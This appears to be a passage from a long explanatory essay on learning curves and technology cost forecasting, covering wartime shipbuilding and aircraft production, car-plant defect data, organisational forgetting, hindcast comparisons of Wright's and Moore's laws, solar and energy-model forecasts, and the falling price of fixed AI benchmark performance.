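Falling quality, however, explains little of the fall in labour hours. Thompson converted the expected cost of repairs and lost service into hours of work, and the total never exceeded 3% of the labour needed for the first ship. Investment mattered far more. In the 1997 draft, Thompson attributes a 45% reduction in hours to the completion of the yard and a 70% reduction to later capital investment, partly offset by a 30% increase that came with a larger workforce. The analysis left only about 5% of the improvement unexplained on average, and Thompson concluded that there was "no room for learning by doing."

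That conclusion is too strong for the evidence in the draft. Thompson attributed all the progress on the first 20 ships to the unfinished yard, although learning would normally be fastest on those ships. To correct for errors in the capital data, he used cumulative output and the date to predict how much equipment the yard had. If workers and managers did learn, this method would credit some of their learning to the equipment. The large estimated effect of capital suggests that it did. A 1% increase in capital appears to reduce hours per ship by 1.6%, and doubling both capital and labour would almost quadruple output.

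Thompson's claim in his published 2001 article is more moderate. He concludes that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning and that most of the productivity gain came from capital, but he still reports a learning effect. His estimates imply that a doubling of experience was associated with a 16% to 20% rise in productivity. The Liberty ships are therefore good evidence that investment can account for much of the gain in a learning curve, but not that shipbuilders learned nothing.

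### Aircraft plants near full capacity

Wartime demand for weapons as a whole did not depend on cost, but the choice of factory could. Ilzetzki (2023) shows in *Learning by Necessity* that this was a problem in studies of aircraft production. The plants that were most productive in January 1944 had generally built the most aircraft by the end of the war in Europe. The government seems to have given more orders to plants that were already productive, so a simple comparison of plants would exaggerate how much they learned from those orders.

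Ilzetzki therefore used changes in demand that had little to do with any one plant. Military leaders based their orders for bombers, fighters, trainers and transport planes on the course of the war. In 1943, for example, they ordered more fighters to escort bombers. Ilzetzki predicted demand for a particular bomber at one plant from the number of bombers all the other plants were making that month. The data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models.

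When demand for a plant's aircraft rose by 1%, its output per hour of labour rose by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was similar after Ilzetzki accounted for floor space and how intensively the plant used it, and also accounting for investment in machinery made almost no difference. This answers part of Thompson's objection, at least for aircraft, because new buildings and equipment can't explain all of the gain in productivity.

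The gains were largest in plants that had little spare capacity. Ilzetzki measured how fully a plant used its capacity by comparing the hours it worked with the hours it would have worked if fully staffed day and night. In plants that started above the median, extra demand raised labour productivity by 60% more than in the others. These busier plants adopted assembly-line methods, sent more work to outside suppliers and did more to prevent absences. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity", because a plant that is already busy can't meet a new order by using idle machines and has to find a better method.

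Busy plants differed from the others in some ways, such as being older. Allowing for age did not weaken the result, but some other difference could still be responsible. The study also can't clearly separate the effects of current and cumulative production, because the two rose together. It is therefore good evidence that demand can raise productivity, but weaker evidence for the specific formula in Wright's law.

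### Where a factory keeps its knowledge

Data from a modern car plant show in more detail how learning happens. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed nearly 200,000 cars through an American manufacturer's assembly plant for a year. The company had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and organised the workers into teams. It then left the equipment essentially unchanged, so new investment can't explain the plant's improvement, though it might explain the shipyards'.

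The researchers measured defects per car instead of cost, because the speed of the line depended partly on demand and holidays. They report that defects fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks, although their rounded weekly figures show a fall from about 70 per car to about 20, which is closer to 70%. By the end of the year there were about 10 defects per car. Each doubling of cumulative production reduced defects by about 19%. This effect did not weaken when the researchers added a time trend, and they could separate the two because cumulative production grew a hundredfold in those eight weeks. Independent inspections of finished cars showed a similar improvement, so the decline was not just a result of workers reporting fewer problems.

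Seven weeks after production began, the plant added a second shift. The new workers had spent only a week watching the first shift, but from the start they made no more defects than the first shift was making by then. Over the year they made 5% to 10% fewer. If the plant's knowledge had been mainly in the original workers' skills, the new workers should have had to repeat much of the same learning.

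Other records from the plant support the same conclusion. The workstations that caused the most defects on one shift also tended to cause the most on the other, even though different people worked there. Defects increased only slightly when more workers than usual were absent. Levitt and colleagues conclude that much of the plant's knowledge lay in its equipment and organisation. Examples could include a better-adjusted tool, a clearer instruction or a part delivered to a more convenient place. The first shift may also have taught the second a great deal in that one week, but this would not explain why the second shift did better than the first.

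This knowledge did not transfer as easily to new products. When the plant introduced a second version of the car, defects on that version started high and took four weeks to fall to the level of the first. A third version still had about 16 defects per car at the end of the year, twice as many as either of the other two. Its introduction also temporarily raised defects on the first version by almost 30%, perhaps because engineers and managers had to focus on the new car. A firm that keeps changing its product may therefore have to repeat some of its learning even if it keeps all its workers.

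Boeing's wartime experience supports the idea that organisations can learn while their workforce becomes less skilled. Ilzetzki (2024), in an appendix to the published version of *Learning by Necessity*, draws on Mishina's history of the B-17 plant. Skilled craftsmen built the early planes by trial and error, but many then joined the armed forces or became supervisors. Boeing replaced them with people who had little factory experience, and the plant did its best work with these new workers. Boeing had divided assembly into smaller tasks, provided drawings and templates that prevented mistakes, and arranged for parts to arrive shortly before workers needed them.

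### Forgetting

Organisations can also lose what they have learned. Staff leave, suppliers close and nobody maintains the tools. Researchers describe this by letting old experience lose some of its value each month:

Eₜ = δ · Eₜ₋₁ + qₜ

E is the experience that is still useful, q is the month's output, and δ is the share of earlier experience that the organisation keeps. Wright's law assumes δ is 1.

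C. Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of Lockheed airliners gives the best-known estimate for aircraft. Ilzetzki cites it for a loss of 5% of experience a month, so δ is 0.95. At that rate, a factory that stopped production for a year would keep 54% of its experience. With a learning rate of 20%, its next plane would cost about 22% more than the last one it built before stopping.

Forgetting also affects costs while a factory is running. If a factory makes 10 planes a month and loses 5% of its experience each month, its experience can't rise above 200 planes' worth, because at that point it loses as much each month as it gains. Its costs then stop falling. If output drops to five planes a month, experience gradually falls to 100 planes' worth and the cost per plane rises by 25%. Someone looking only at output and cost could mistake this for a loss of economies of scale.

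The speed of forgetting is uncertain. In a 2007 article, Thompson returned to the Liberty ships and found that knowledge at the yards faded more slowly than earlier research on wartime shipbuilding had suggested. At the car plant, Levitt and colleagues estimated that 3% to 7% of experience was lost each week, which would leave only 3% to 20% of the initial experience after a 45-week production year. That is much faster than Benkard's figure for aircraft, but the evidence is weak because the plant never stopped for long and allowing for forgetting barely improved the equation's fit to the data.

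If forgetting is fast, the timing of a subsidy matters as well as its size. A government that buys 100 reactors or aircraft in one burst and then none for ten years may have to pay for much of the same learning again. Steady orders for the same total number would preserve more of it. The loss also depends on where the knowledge is stored. Good drawings and well-kept tools can last through a pause in which workers leave, although they may be of little use if the next product has a different design.

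### From wartime factories to software and AI

Wartime conditions did not always make it easier for factories to learn. The government paid most aircraft companies' costs plus a fee, so they gained little from saving money. A private company that keeps the savings from a better method might learn faster. Ordinary labour problems also continued despite wartime patriotism. Ilzetzki notes that workers in aircraft plants missed about 6% of their hours and that the country had 4,956 strikes in 1944.

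A more serious difference is that wartime factories made thousands of copies of nearly fixed designs. Software companies can copy a finished program for almost nothing, so the number of copies is a poor guide to their costs. They spend most of their money on developing the program and, for many products, running it for customers. AI companies also replace their models often, and the car plant's trouble with new versions suggests that experience may carry over only partly from one design to the next.

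Some parts of the AI industry resemble a factory. Engineers who run a model for millions of users can see which steps waste time or computing power, and other companies manufacture the chips and servers. Extra demand could lower the cost of both running models and making hardware, especially when capacity is short and firms have a strong reason to find better methods. Research on algorithms may also lower the cost of AI even if use doesn't grow, much as outside improvements did in Nordhaus's model.

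AI usage data are also poor evidence of whether usage lowers costs, because people use AI more when it gets cheaper or better, and developers keep improving it while usage grows. To measure the effect of usage on cost, researchers would need a large change in demand unrelated to price or quality, such as the war created for aircraft. Without one, a learning rate fitted to AI prices and usage could largely measure how strongly customers respond to lower prices.

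## How well past trends predict cost, from data on many technologies

Even if production causes only about half of a fall in cost, as the wartime data suggest, a learning rate can forecast the cost well if the other causes continue as before. Researchers test how often those causes do so with hindcasts, in which they apply a forecasting rule to the data available at some past date and compare its forecasts with the costs that followed.

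### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues ran hindcasts on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources. They took every series they could find that recorded both production and cost (or price) for at least 10 years without a gap, in the same unit throughout. The longest covers 39 years. They compared six formulas, all of which relate the logarithm of unit cost to time, to production or to both:

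| Law | What unit cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Generalized Moore's law | Time |
| Wright's law | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright's law | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard's law | The current year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's law | The current year's production and cumulative production before it |
| Nordhaus's law | Time and cumulative production |

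For each technology and each possible starting year, the researchers fitted the formulas to the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year. They dropped Nordhaus's law because it forecast so badly, which left 37,745 forecast errors from the other five formulas.

Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but only by a small margin. Goddard's law did worse than the others at short range, and Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's did worse at long range. Moore's law also did somewhat worse at long range, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The comparison slightly favoured Wright's law because its forecasts used the actual cumulative production for the year being forecast, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

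The errors of all five laws grew in much the same way. If h is the number of years ahead, the typical error was roughly:

√|log₁₀(actual cost / forecast cost)| = 0.17 + 0.025 · h

| Years ahead | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | a factor of 1.2 |
| 10 | a factor of 1.5 |
| 20 | a factor of 2.8 |

So if a product costs $100 ten years after a forecast, the typical forecast would have been about $67 or $150. That is accurate enough to distinguish a technology that is getting much cheaper from one that isn't, but not to set a factory's budget.

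Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the formulas used to predict cost. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium, none of which is known for rapid change, were among the easiest to forecast.

Under Goddard's law, all progress comes from economies of scale. Nagy and colleagues found that the law predicts poorly over short periods, which they take as a sign that producers also learn, but decently overall, which they take as a sign that scale matters too. Neither inference is strong, because a fall in output would best separate the two explanations, and yearly output rarely fell much in their data.

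Nordhaus's law can always fit past data at least as well as Wright's law or Moore's law, because it includes both as special cases. It failed at prediction because time and cumulative production usually rise together, so small random movements in the data can lead to absurd answers.

Take again an industry whose cumulative production grows by 10% a year while its cost falls by 5%. Its data fit an exponent of 0.5 with no time trend, but also an exponent of 2 combined with a time trend that raises cost by 15% a year, since −20% and +15% add up to −5%. The formulas agree about the past and disagree completely once growth slows to 5% a year:

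| Formula | Forecast change in cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Moore's law | −39% |
| Wright's law, exponent 0.5 | −22% |
| Nordhaus's law, exponent 2 and a rising time trend | +65% |

The extra term improved the fit to old data by matching chance variations that did not recur, which statisticians call overfitting. More elaborate formulas that add patents or research budgets may also overfit, because most series have only ten or twenty yearly observations.

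### Why Wright's and Moore's laws give similar forecasts

It is odd that Wright's law and Moore's law forecast almost equally well, given how different their explanations of progress are. Sahal worked out why in 1979. Suppose cost falls at a steady rate m and cumulative production grows at a steady rate g:

C = C₀ · e^(−mt)

x = x₀ · e^(gt)

The second equation gives t = ln(x/x₀)/g. Putting this into the first gives:

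C = C₀ · (x/x₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with the exponent b = m/g. If m is 0.10 and g is 0.30, b is one third and the learning rate is about 21%. An analyst would find that learning rate whether or not production had any effect on cost.

Real data follow Sahal's formula closely. In Lafond and colleagues' data on 51 products, the cost of solar panels fell at a rate of 0.121 while cumulative production grew at 0.318. The ratio of these rates is 0.38, the same as the exponent they get by fitting Wright's law directly. The match is looser where growth was erratic. For Danish wind turbines, the ratio is 0.11 and the fitted exponent is 0.07, which correspond to learning rates of 7% and 5%.

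Cumulative production rarely grows erratically, because adding up each year's output smooths out booms and slumps. The yearly growth rate of primary aluminium output had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, compared with only 4 for cumulative output. In most industries, cumulative production therefore grows at a nearly constant rate, so Wright's law, which uses it to predict cost, adds little to Moore's law, which uses time. When Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws on their 51 products, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even with production known in advance. The two laws also tended to err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

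Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. If the growth of cumulative production slows to 0.10 in the example with m = 0.10 and g = 0.30, Moore's law still forecasts a 63% fall in cost over the next ten years, but Wright's law forecasts a 28% fall. Researchers have few records of such slowdowns, and the evidence is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 comparison by Alberth in which experience curves forecast costs far better than time trends did. They also cite work by Magee and others, who measured experience by yearly patents and found that costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where patents did not grow exponentially.

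Forecasting cost with Wright's law also requires a forecast of production, which can matter as much as the learning rate. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) projects that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $1,600 at the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. In its central scenario, the mass launched grows by 13.3% a year, the average since 2010. Those figures imply that cost falls by about 60% each time the mass launched doubles, which is far outside the usual range of learning rates. The study also found that progress sped up around 2010, so the forecast depends on that faster pace lasting another fifteen years.

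### From a trend to a range of outcomes

A single number is a poor forecast when errors are this large. Farmer and Lafond developed a method that turns a cost series into a range with stated odds. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

ln C(t + 1) = ln C(t) − m + shock

In a random walk, the cost falls each year at its average rate, m, plus or minus a random shock, and the effect of each shock persists. A forecast therefore starts from the latest cost and does not assume a return to the earlier trend line. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a line through the whole history and extended it, which implies that a cost above the line will soon drop back to it.

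Let v be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and n the number of past yearly changes in the data. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error h years ahead is:

V(h) = v² · (h + h²/n)

The first term, h, comes from future shocks. The second, h²/n, comes from error in the estimated trend, which accumulates over each year of the forecast. For a ten-year forecast (h = 10) based on five yearly changes (n = 5), the terms are 10 and 20, so most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the trend. With 33 yearly changes, the second term falls to about 3.

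Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts, none more than 20 years ahead and each made from only six years of data. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted. One reason is that fast years tend to follow fast years and slow years follow slow ones, so shocks add up instead of cancelling. Allowing for this with a persistence parameter, θ, gives:

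V(h) = v²/(1 + θ²) · [(1 + 2θ(n − 1)/n + θ²) · (h + h²/n) − 2θ]

With the persistence parameter θ set to 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at almost every horizon. The researchers chose 0.63 to produce that match, so the overall size of the errors doesn't count as a successful prediction. How the errors grew with time is better evidence, because the researchers could not have fitted all twenty horizons separately by adjusting one parameter. When they averaged the persistence measured in each series, they got only 0.25. Perhaps the higher value compensates for occasional shifts in the trends. Beyond eleven years, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast.

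Their solar data can serve as a worked example. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, m was 0.10, v was 0.15, and there were 33 yearly changes. The central forecast for 2023 is:

0.82 · e^(−0.10 × 10) = $0.30

With θ at 0.63, V(10) is 0.53 and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.73. A 95% range extends about two standard deviations either way, or 1.46 on the logarithmic scale, which means dividing and multiplying $0.30 by 4.3. The value of θ makes a visible difference:

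| Persistence of shocks (θ) | Central forecast for 2023 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.30 | $0.10 to $0.89 |
| 0.23, the value Lafond and colleagues used | $0.30 | $0.08 to $1.08 |
| 0.63 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |

The widest of these ranges includes costs above the 2013 level, even with 33 years of data on one of the most consistent declines on record. The range is still useful for decisions because it shows how likely different costs are. Suppose a rival product cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and its price never changes. The formula gives panels a 45% chance of being cheaper than the rival after ten years and a 78% chance after twenty.

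Extending the same forecast to 2025 gives a central price of $0.25 and a range of $0.05 to $1.27. Chinese panels sold wholesale that year for about $0.10, or roughly $0.07 in 2013 money. Under the forecast, a price that low had about a one in fifteen chance, although part of the difference from the central price arose because manufacturers were selling at a loss.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve quickly are harder to forecast. On average, v was about 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. That gives a v of about 0.06 for a product whose cost falls at a rate of 0.05 a year, and about 0.40 for one whose cost falls at 0.50. They don't know why. Investors may have to accept more risk to get faster progress, or fast progress may amplify every disturbance.

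The ranges allow for sudden breaks in a trend only to the extent that such breaks occurred in the data. Farmer and Lafond argue that breaks are not large or common enough to ruin the method, which is true on average. But the cost of DNA sequencing fell 900-fold between 2007 and 2011, after six years of far slower decline, and a range built from those six years would have had to be extraordinarily wide to include that fall.

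### A solar forecast and the actual costs

Nagy and colleagues ended their 2013 paper by forecasting the cost of electricity from solar panels on homes, applying Moore's law to data from 1977 to 2009. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents for 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The ranges show the typical size of an error and are not 95% ranges, so a result somewhat outside them wouldn't be surprising.

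The 2020 forecast by Nagy and colleagues was too low. It was for home systems, and they estimated that large installations produce electricity for about two thirds of the residential cost, so the forecast corresponds to 4 cents for a solar farm. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new solar farms that year at about 5.7 cents.

The agency's 2020 estimates for home systems ranged from about 5.5 cents to about 24 cents, depending on the country. Only the cheapest markets had reached 6 cents, and the most expensive were at twice the upper end of the forecast range. Inflation explains a little of the gap. The forecast was right that solar power would become much cheaper, but it was too optimistic about home systems.

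Part of the error probably comes from the starting point. Solar costs had risen in the years before 2009 because materials were expensive. The fitted line ran below the latest data, so the forecast began with a sharp one-year drop. The researchers noted this and expected the rise to be temporary, as industry experts did. Home systems also include wiring, permits and roof work, which have fallen in cost more slowly than the panels.

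### Energy models

Projections from models of the world energy system were wrong by much more, and in the opposite direction. Governments use integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and the climate together, to estimate what climate policies would cost. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020.

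| | Yearly fall | Total fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Upper limit of all projections | under 6% | under 46% |
| Actual | 15% | 80% |

None of the 2,905 projections came close to what happened. Modellers can answer that the projections were meant to describe what would follow from certain assumptions, not to forecast. But Way and colleagues found that the error persisted when they looked only at scenarios with ambitious climate policy and rapid innovation. They add that a forecast made in 2010 with plain Wright's law was far more accurate about 2020. According to *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

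Many of these models already contained Wright's law. Way and colleagues blame the restrictions modellers add to it, such as cost floors and limits on how fast a technology can spread. Modellers need some restrictions, because a model with perfect foresight might otherwise project solar farms being built faster than is possible. Actual costs have since fallen below many of the assumed floors.

Way and colleagues leave cost floors out of their forecasts, saying they know of no evidence for them. They combine Wright's law with the random-walk method to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers. In hindcasts, most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% ranges. The forecasts for electrolyzers, which have a short and erratic record, were less accurate. The researchers also estimated a roughly 80% chance that replacing fossil fuels by about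 2050 would cost less than continuing to use them.

One objection to that conclusion is that prices may have a floor. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, in *Is solar power getting cheaper*, "There could be floors these prices smash into on their way down". Solar prices had just risen in early 2021 because silicon was scarce. Way and colleagues reply that their ranges allow for such setbacks, since similar ones occurred in the past. This accounts for temporary shortages but not for a permanent floor. Prices have fallen below the floors that modellers once assumed, but panels still require glass, metal and land, so a lower floor could exist. Leaving out a floor matters most at the low end of the forecast for 2050, where solar electricity costs about $2 per megawatt-hour, or a fifth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

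The case for a fast transition depends on costs continuing to fall, whether or not subsidies cause the decline. Another objection to it is that production may cause only part of the decline, so building solar farms faster would save less. Way and colleagues acknowledge that experience does not directly lower costs, and they repeated the analysis with Moore's law, in which production has no effect on cost. The fast transition then saved even more compared with the alternatives, because costs kept falling after growth slowed.

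Atouife and Jenkins warn against putting different types of electrolyzer on one curve. They also object to using one curve for the whole world, because assumptions about which regions learn from each other can materially change a forecast even at the same learning rate. A single worldwide curve seems more reasonable for solar and wind power. The Oxford Smith School (2023) reports that between 2010 and 2020, solar costs fell 87% in Britain and 85% globally, and onshore wind costs fell 52% in Britain and 54% globally. Britain had a de facto ban on onshore wind for part of that time, so its wind costs evidently fell mainly because of progress elsewhere.

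Way and colleagues forecast cost for a given amount of building, but not how much will be built. They think their fast scenario is plausible because it continues recent growth for about a decade, and they say it will probably need government support. The 80% figure covers only uncertainty about costs, not the chance that planning rules, power grids or politics will slow construction.

### Expert judgement

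The usual alternative to extending a trend is to ask experts. Meng and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They collected cost ranges that experts had given in past years, used Wright's law and Moore's law to produce ranges from the data available at the time, and checked both sets against costs in 2019.

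The trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer overall. The experts' main fault was overconfidence, which seems to continue, since their ranges for 2030 were mostly narrower than the models' ranges.

Both approaches underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is a change across the whole energy sector, as governments and markets turned towards clean energy. If so, the errors for the six technologies are not independent. One political shift could have made them all cheaper than forecast, and a reversal could make the next forecasts too optimistic. Six technologies measured in one year are too few to show that trend models are generally too cautious, especially since long-range forecasts for Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies tended to be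 slightly too optimistic.

Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Experts may have a stake in the technology, or may repeat what their colleagues believe. A model that extrapolated the cost trend would have done better in this case, because nuclear power was getting more expensive.

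Even so, experts are often the only source of information on emerging technologies, because nobody has yet collected data on them, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a climate research centre's account of the same study. Expert forecasts have therefore been compared with trends only for technologies that already have data.

### Technologies missing from the databases

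The databases have the same survivorship bias as records of prototypes. Nagy and colleagues needed ten unbroken years of data, so they could not include a product that failed after four. Most of the series come from published experience curves, which researchers are more likely to draw for products that got cheaper. Many of the chemicals come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, a firm that promoted the experience curve to its clients. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably has a strong bias.

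Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline, among them nuclear electricity, crude oil, gasoline, maize and sugar. Lafond and colleagues also removed electric ranges, because production hadn't grown. The error ranges therefore apply to technologies that improve, and a forecaster has to decide beforehand whether a new product will be one of them.

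Farmer and Lafond decided which products counted as improving technologies by testing each one's whole record, including years that the hindcasts then treated as unknown. Someone forecasting in 1970 could not have known which products would still look like improving technologies in 1990. They report that removing various series made little difference to their results, which is reassuring about the data they had but can't show what would happen if they added products that nobody recorded.

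Suppose 100 new products each get 10% cheaper every year for five years. The decline continues for 60 of them, while the other 40 stop getting cheaper, lose their buyers and disappear before the tenth year. A database limited to products with at least ten years of data will contain only the 60. Hindcasts from the fifth year will then show the trend continuing every time, although it continued for only 60 of the original 100 products.

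Nobody knows what proportion of all technologies get cheaper over time. In Farmer and Lafond's collection, 80% of the technologies improved significantly, but Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the "vast majority" of technologies have stayed roughly constant. One of their examples is capturing and storing carbon dioxide, which has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use by oil companies. Both statements can be true if the databases mostly contain the exceptions, the technologies whose costs fell.

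For a product with no cost history, such as a new kind of robot, forecasters could combine expert judgement with past data. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Because experts estimate future costs badly, they instead rate how complex each component is and how much producers must adapt it to each customer or site. The researchers then use data on older technologies with similar ratings to convert those ratings into a range of learning rates.

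Sievert and colleagues checked the method against the actual costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrating solar plants, and the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of those costs. This is promising, but the experts were rating technologies whose success or failure they already knew. All three had also lasted long enough to have a cost record. A harder test would be to publish ratings for twenty products that have just gone on sale, then compare the forecasts with the products' costs ten years later, including the costs of those that failed.

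## The falling price of a given level of AI performance

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are too new for most cost databases, which require about ten years of data. OpenAI fully released GPT-3, its first widely sold model, only in November 2021, and detailed price records cover about three years. In that time the price of a given level of performance has fallen faster than the cost of any technology discussed so far, but the best performance available has often become more expensive.

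### From token prices to the price of a score

Companies charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. They set one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes. Output includes the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Researchers measure performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. With token prices in dollars per million, the cost of one benchmark question is:

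cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists the prices of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 200-token question with a 300-token answer costs $0.0004. If Luna also generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, the cost is about 30 times higher.

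The price at fixed performance is the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given score. Suppose one model scores 75% for 30 cents a question, another scores 70% for 5 cents, and a third scores 80% for 10 cents. The price of a 75% score is then 10 cents a question, because the third model is the cheapest that scores at least 75%.

The price per token alone can be misleading. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), an article by the research group Epoch AI, gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost was about a third as much. Conversely, a new model with cheaper tokens can cost more in total if it uses many more of them.

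### Epoch AI's estimate

The most extensive study of these prices so far is a report from the same research group. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the report's results for five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, the sciences and games of skill such as chess. On average, the price of a given score fell 47% per quarter. At that rate, the price after a year is 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of what it was, which is a 13-fold fall. The annual fall was 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

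One of their examples is a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, achieving that score cost 30 cents a question with a model they call o3 (the version OpenAI released that month was the smaller o3-mini). Less than 18 months later, Luna could match it for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall. At the average rate of 13-fold per year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

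Roodman and Bye also compare AI with older technologies. Their multiples are consistent with ratios of m, the rate of decline in the generalized Moore's law. For AI, m is ln 13, or about 2.57, and dividing it by each multiple gives the yearly falls in this table:

| Technology | AI's rate of decline compared with it | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI at fixed performance | – | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 4 times as fast | 47% |
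| Computing power | 6 times as fast | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 times as fast | 13% |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 54 times as fast | 5% |

The comparison somewhat favours AI, because it covers only a few early years of AI but much longer periods for other technologies. In the four years after laboratories changed their method, sequencing costs fell 82% a year, and AI prices have fallen only about 1.5 times as fast. Nobody knows what AI's average rate of decline will be over twenty years.

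Even the five-year figure for AI is less certain than it looks. Roodman and Bye write that prices have fallen 13-fold a year for the past five years, but their detailed calculations cover only about three. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, quotes the full report's average as covering "the past three years". Roodman and Bye's coarser evidence for the period back to November 2021 suggests a similar rate.

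The decline also slows as a level of performance gets older. The price falls 66% per quarter (75-fold per year) at first, but only 32% per quarter (4.7-fold per year) two years later. If the rate slows evenly in between, a new level of performance becomes about 350 times cheaper in its first two years. If the initial rate lasted, it would become 5,600 times cheaper. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors reach it.

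### Gundlach and colleagues' estimate

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline of about 5- to 10-fold per year. They collected old token prices from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025, taking the cheapest provider of each model. They then multiplied those prices by the number of tokens each model had used on three benchmarks, and fitted:

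ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(s/(1 − s)) + β₂ · t

Here s is the model's score and t is time in years. The s term accounts for better models costing more, so β₂ shows how fast the cost of a given score changes. For example, a β₂ of −1.6 means that the cost falls fivefold each year.

Their main results include only models that offered good value when they came out, meaning that no earlier model was both cheaper and better. They repeated the analysis for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and for all models:

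| Benchmark | Yearly fall, good-value models (90% range) | Good-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold | 3.8-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | 1.6-fold |

The software result comes from only 13 price records and is compatible with no decline at all.

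Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to estimate how much of the price decline comes from better algorithms. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so competition leaves them little room to charge more than it costs to run. The price of chips with a given performance fell about 30% a year, which by itself makes AI 1.43 times cheaper each year. Dividing the total annual decline, a factor of 4.6 or 4.7, by 1.43 leaves a factor of a little over 3. The researchers call this remainder algorithmic progress, a term that here includes better training data and distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one.

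That estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Among all open-weight models, not just the good-value ones, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold per year, less than cheaper chips alone would produce. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers aim for speed or for skills that the benchmark doesn't cover. The figure of 3 therefore describes progress among the best-value models on a particular test.

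### Why the estimates differ

An earlier study by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found the widest range, with prices falling 9-fold to 900-fold per year depending on the benchmark and the score. They tracked the price per token but not the number of tokens each model used. Reasoning models generate many more tokens than older models, so this method can greatly overstate how much cheaper a finished answer has become. The study also used far fewer models per benchmark than Gundlach's.

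The two newer studies both estimate the cost of reaching a score, but they cover different periods. Gundlach's data end in November 2025, so they exclude the price cuts of 2026. The estimates also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Erol and others that found that costs fell 24.5-fold per year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

How long ago models first reached a performance level probably explains much of the remaining difference. When Gundlach and colleagues divided models into bands by GPQA score, the price fell 31-fold per year in the top band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Models reached the low scores first, which fits the slowdown that Roodman and Bye found. Even if researchers agree on every price, an average over many recent records will show a faster decline than an average over scores that were already easy in 2024.

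### OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI test

The first high score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids, was expensive. The solver sees a few examples, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5%, at an estimated cost of $4,560 per task, whereas people would do the tasks for about $5 each.

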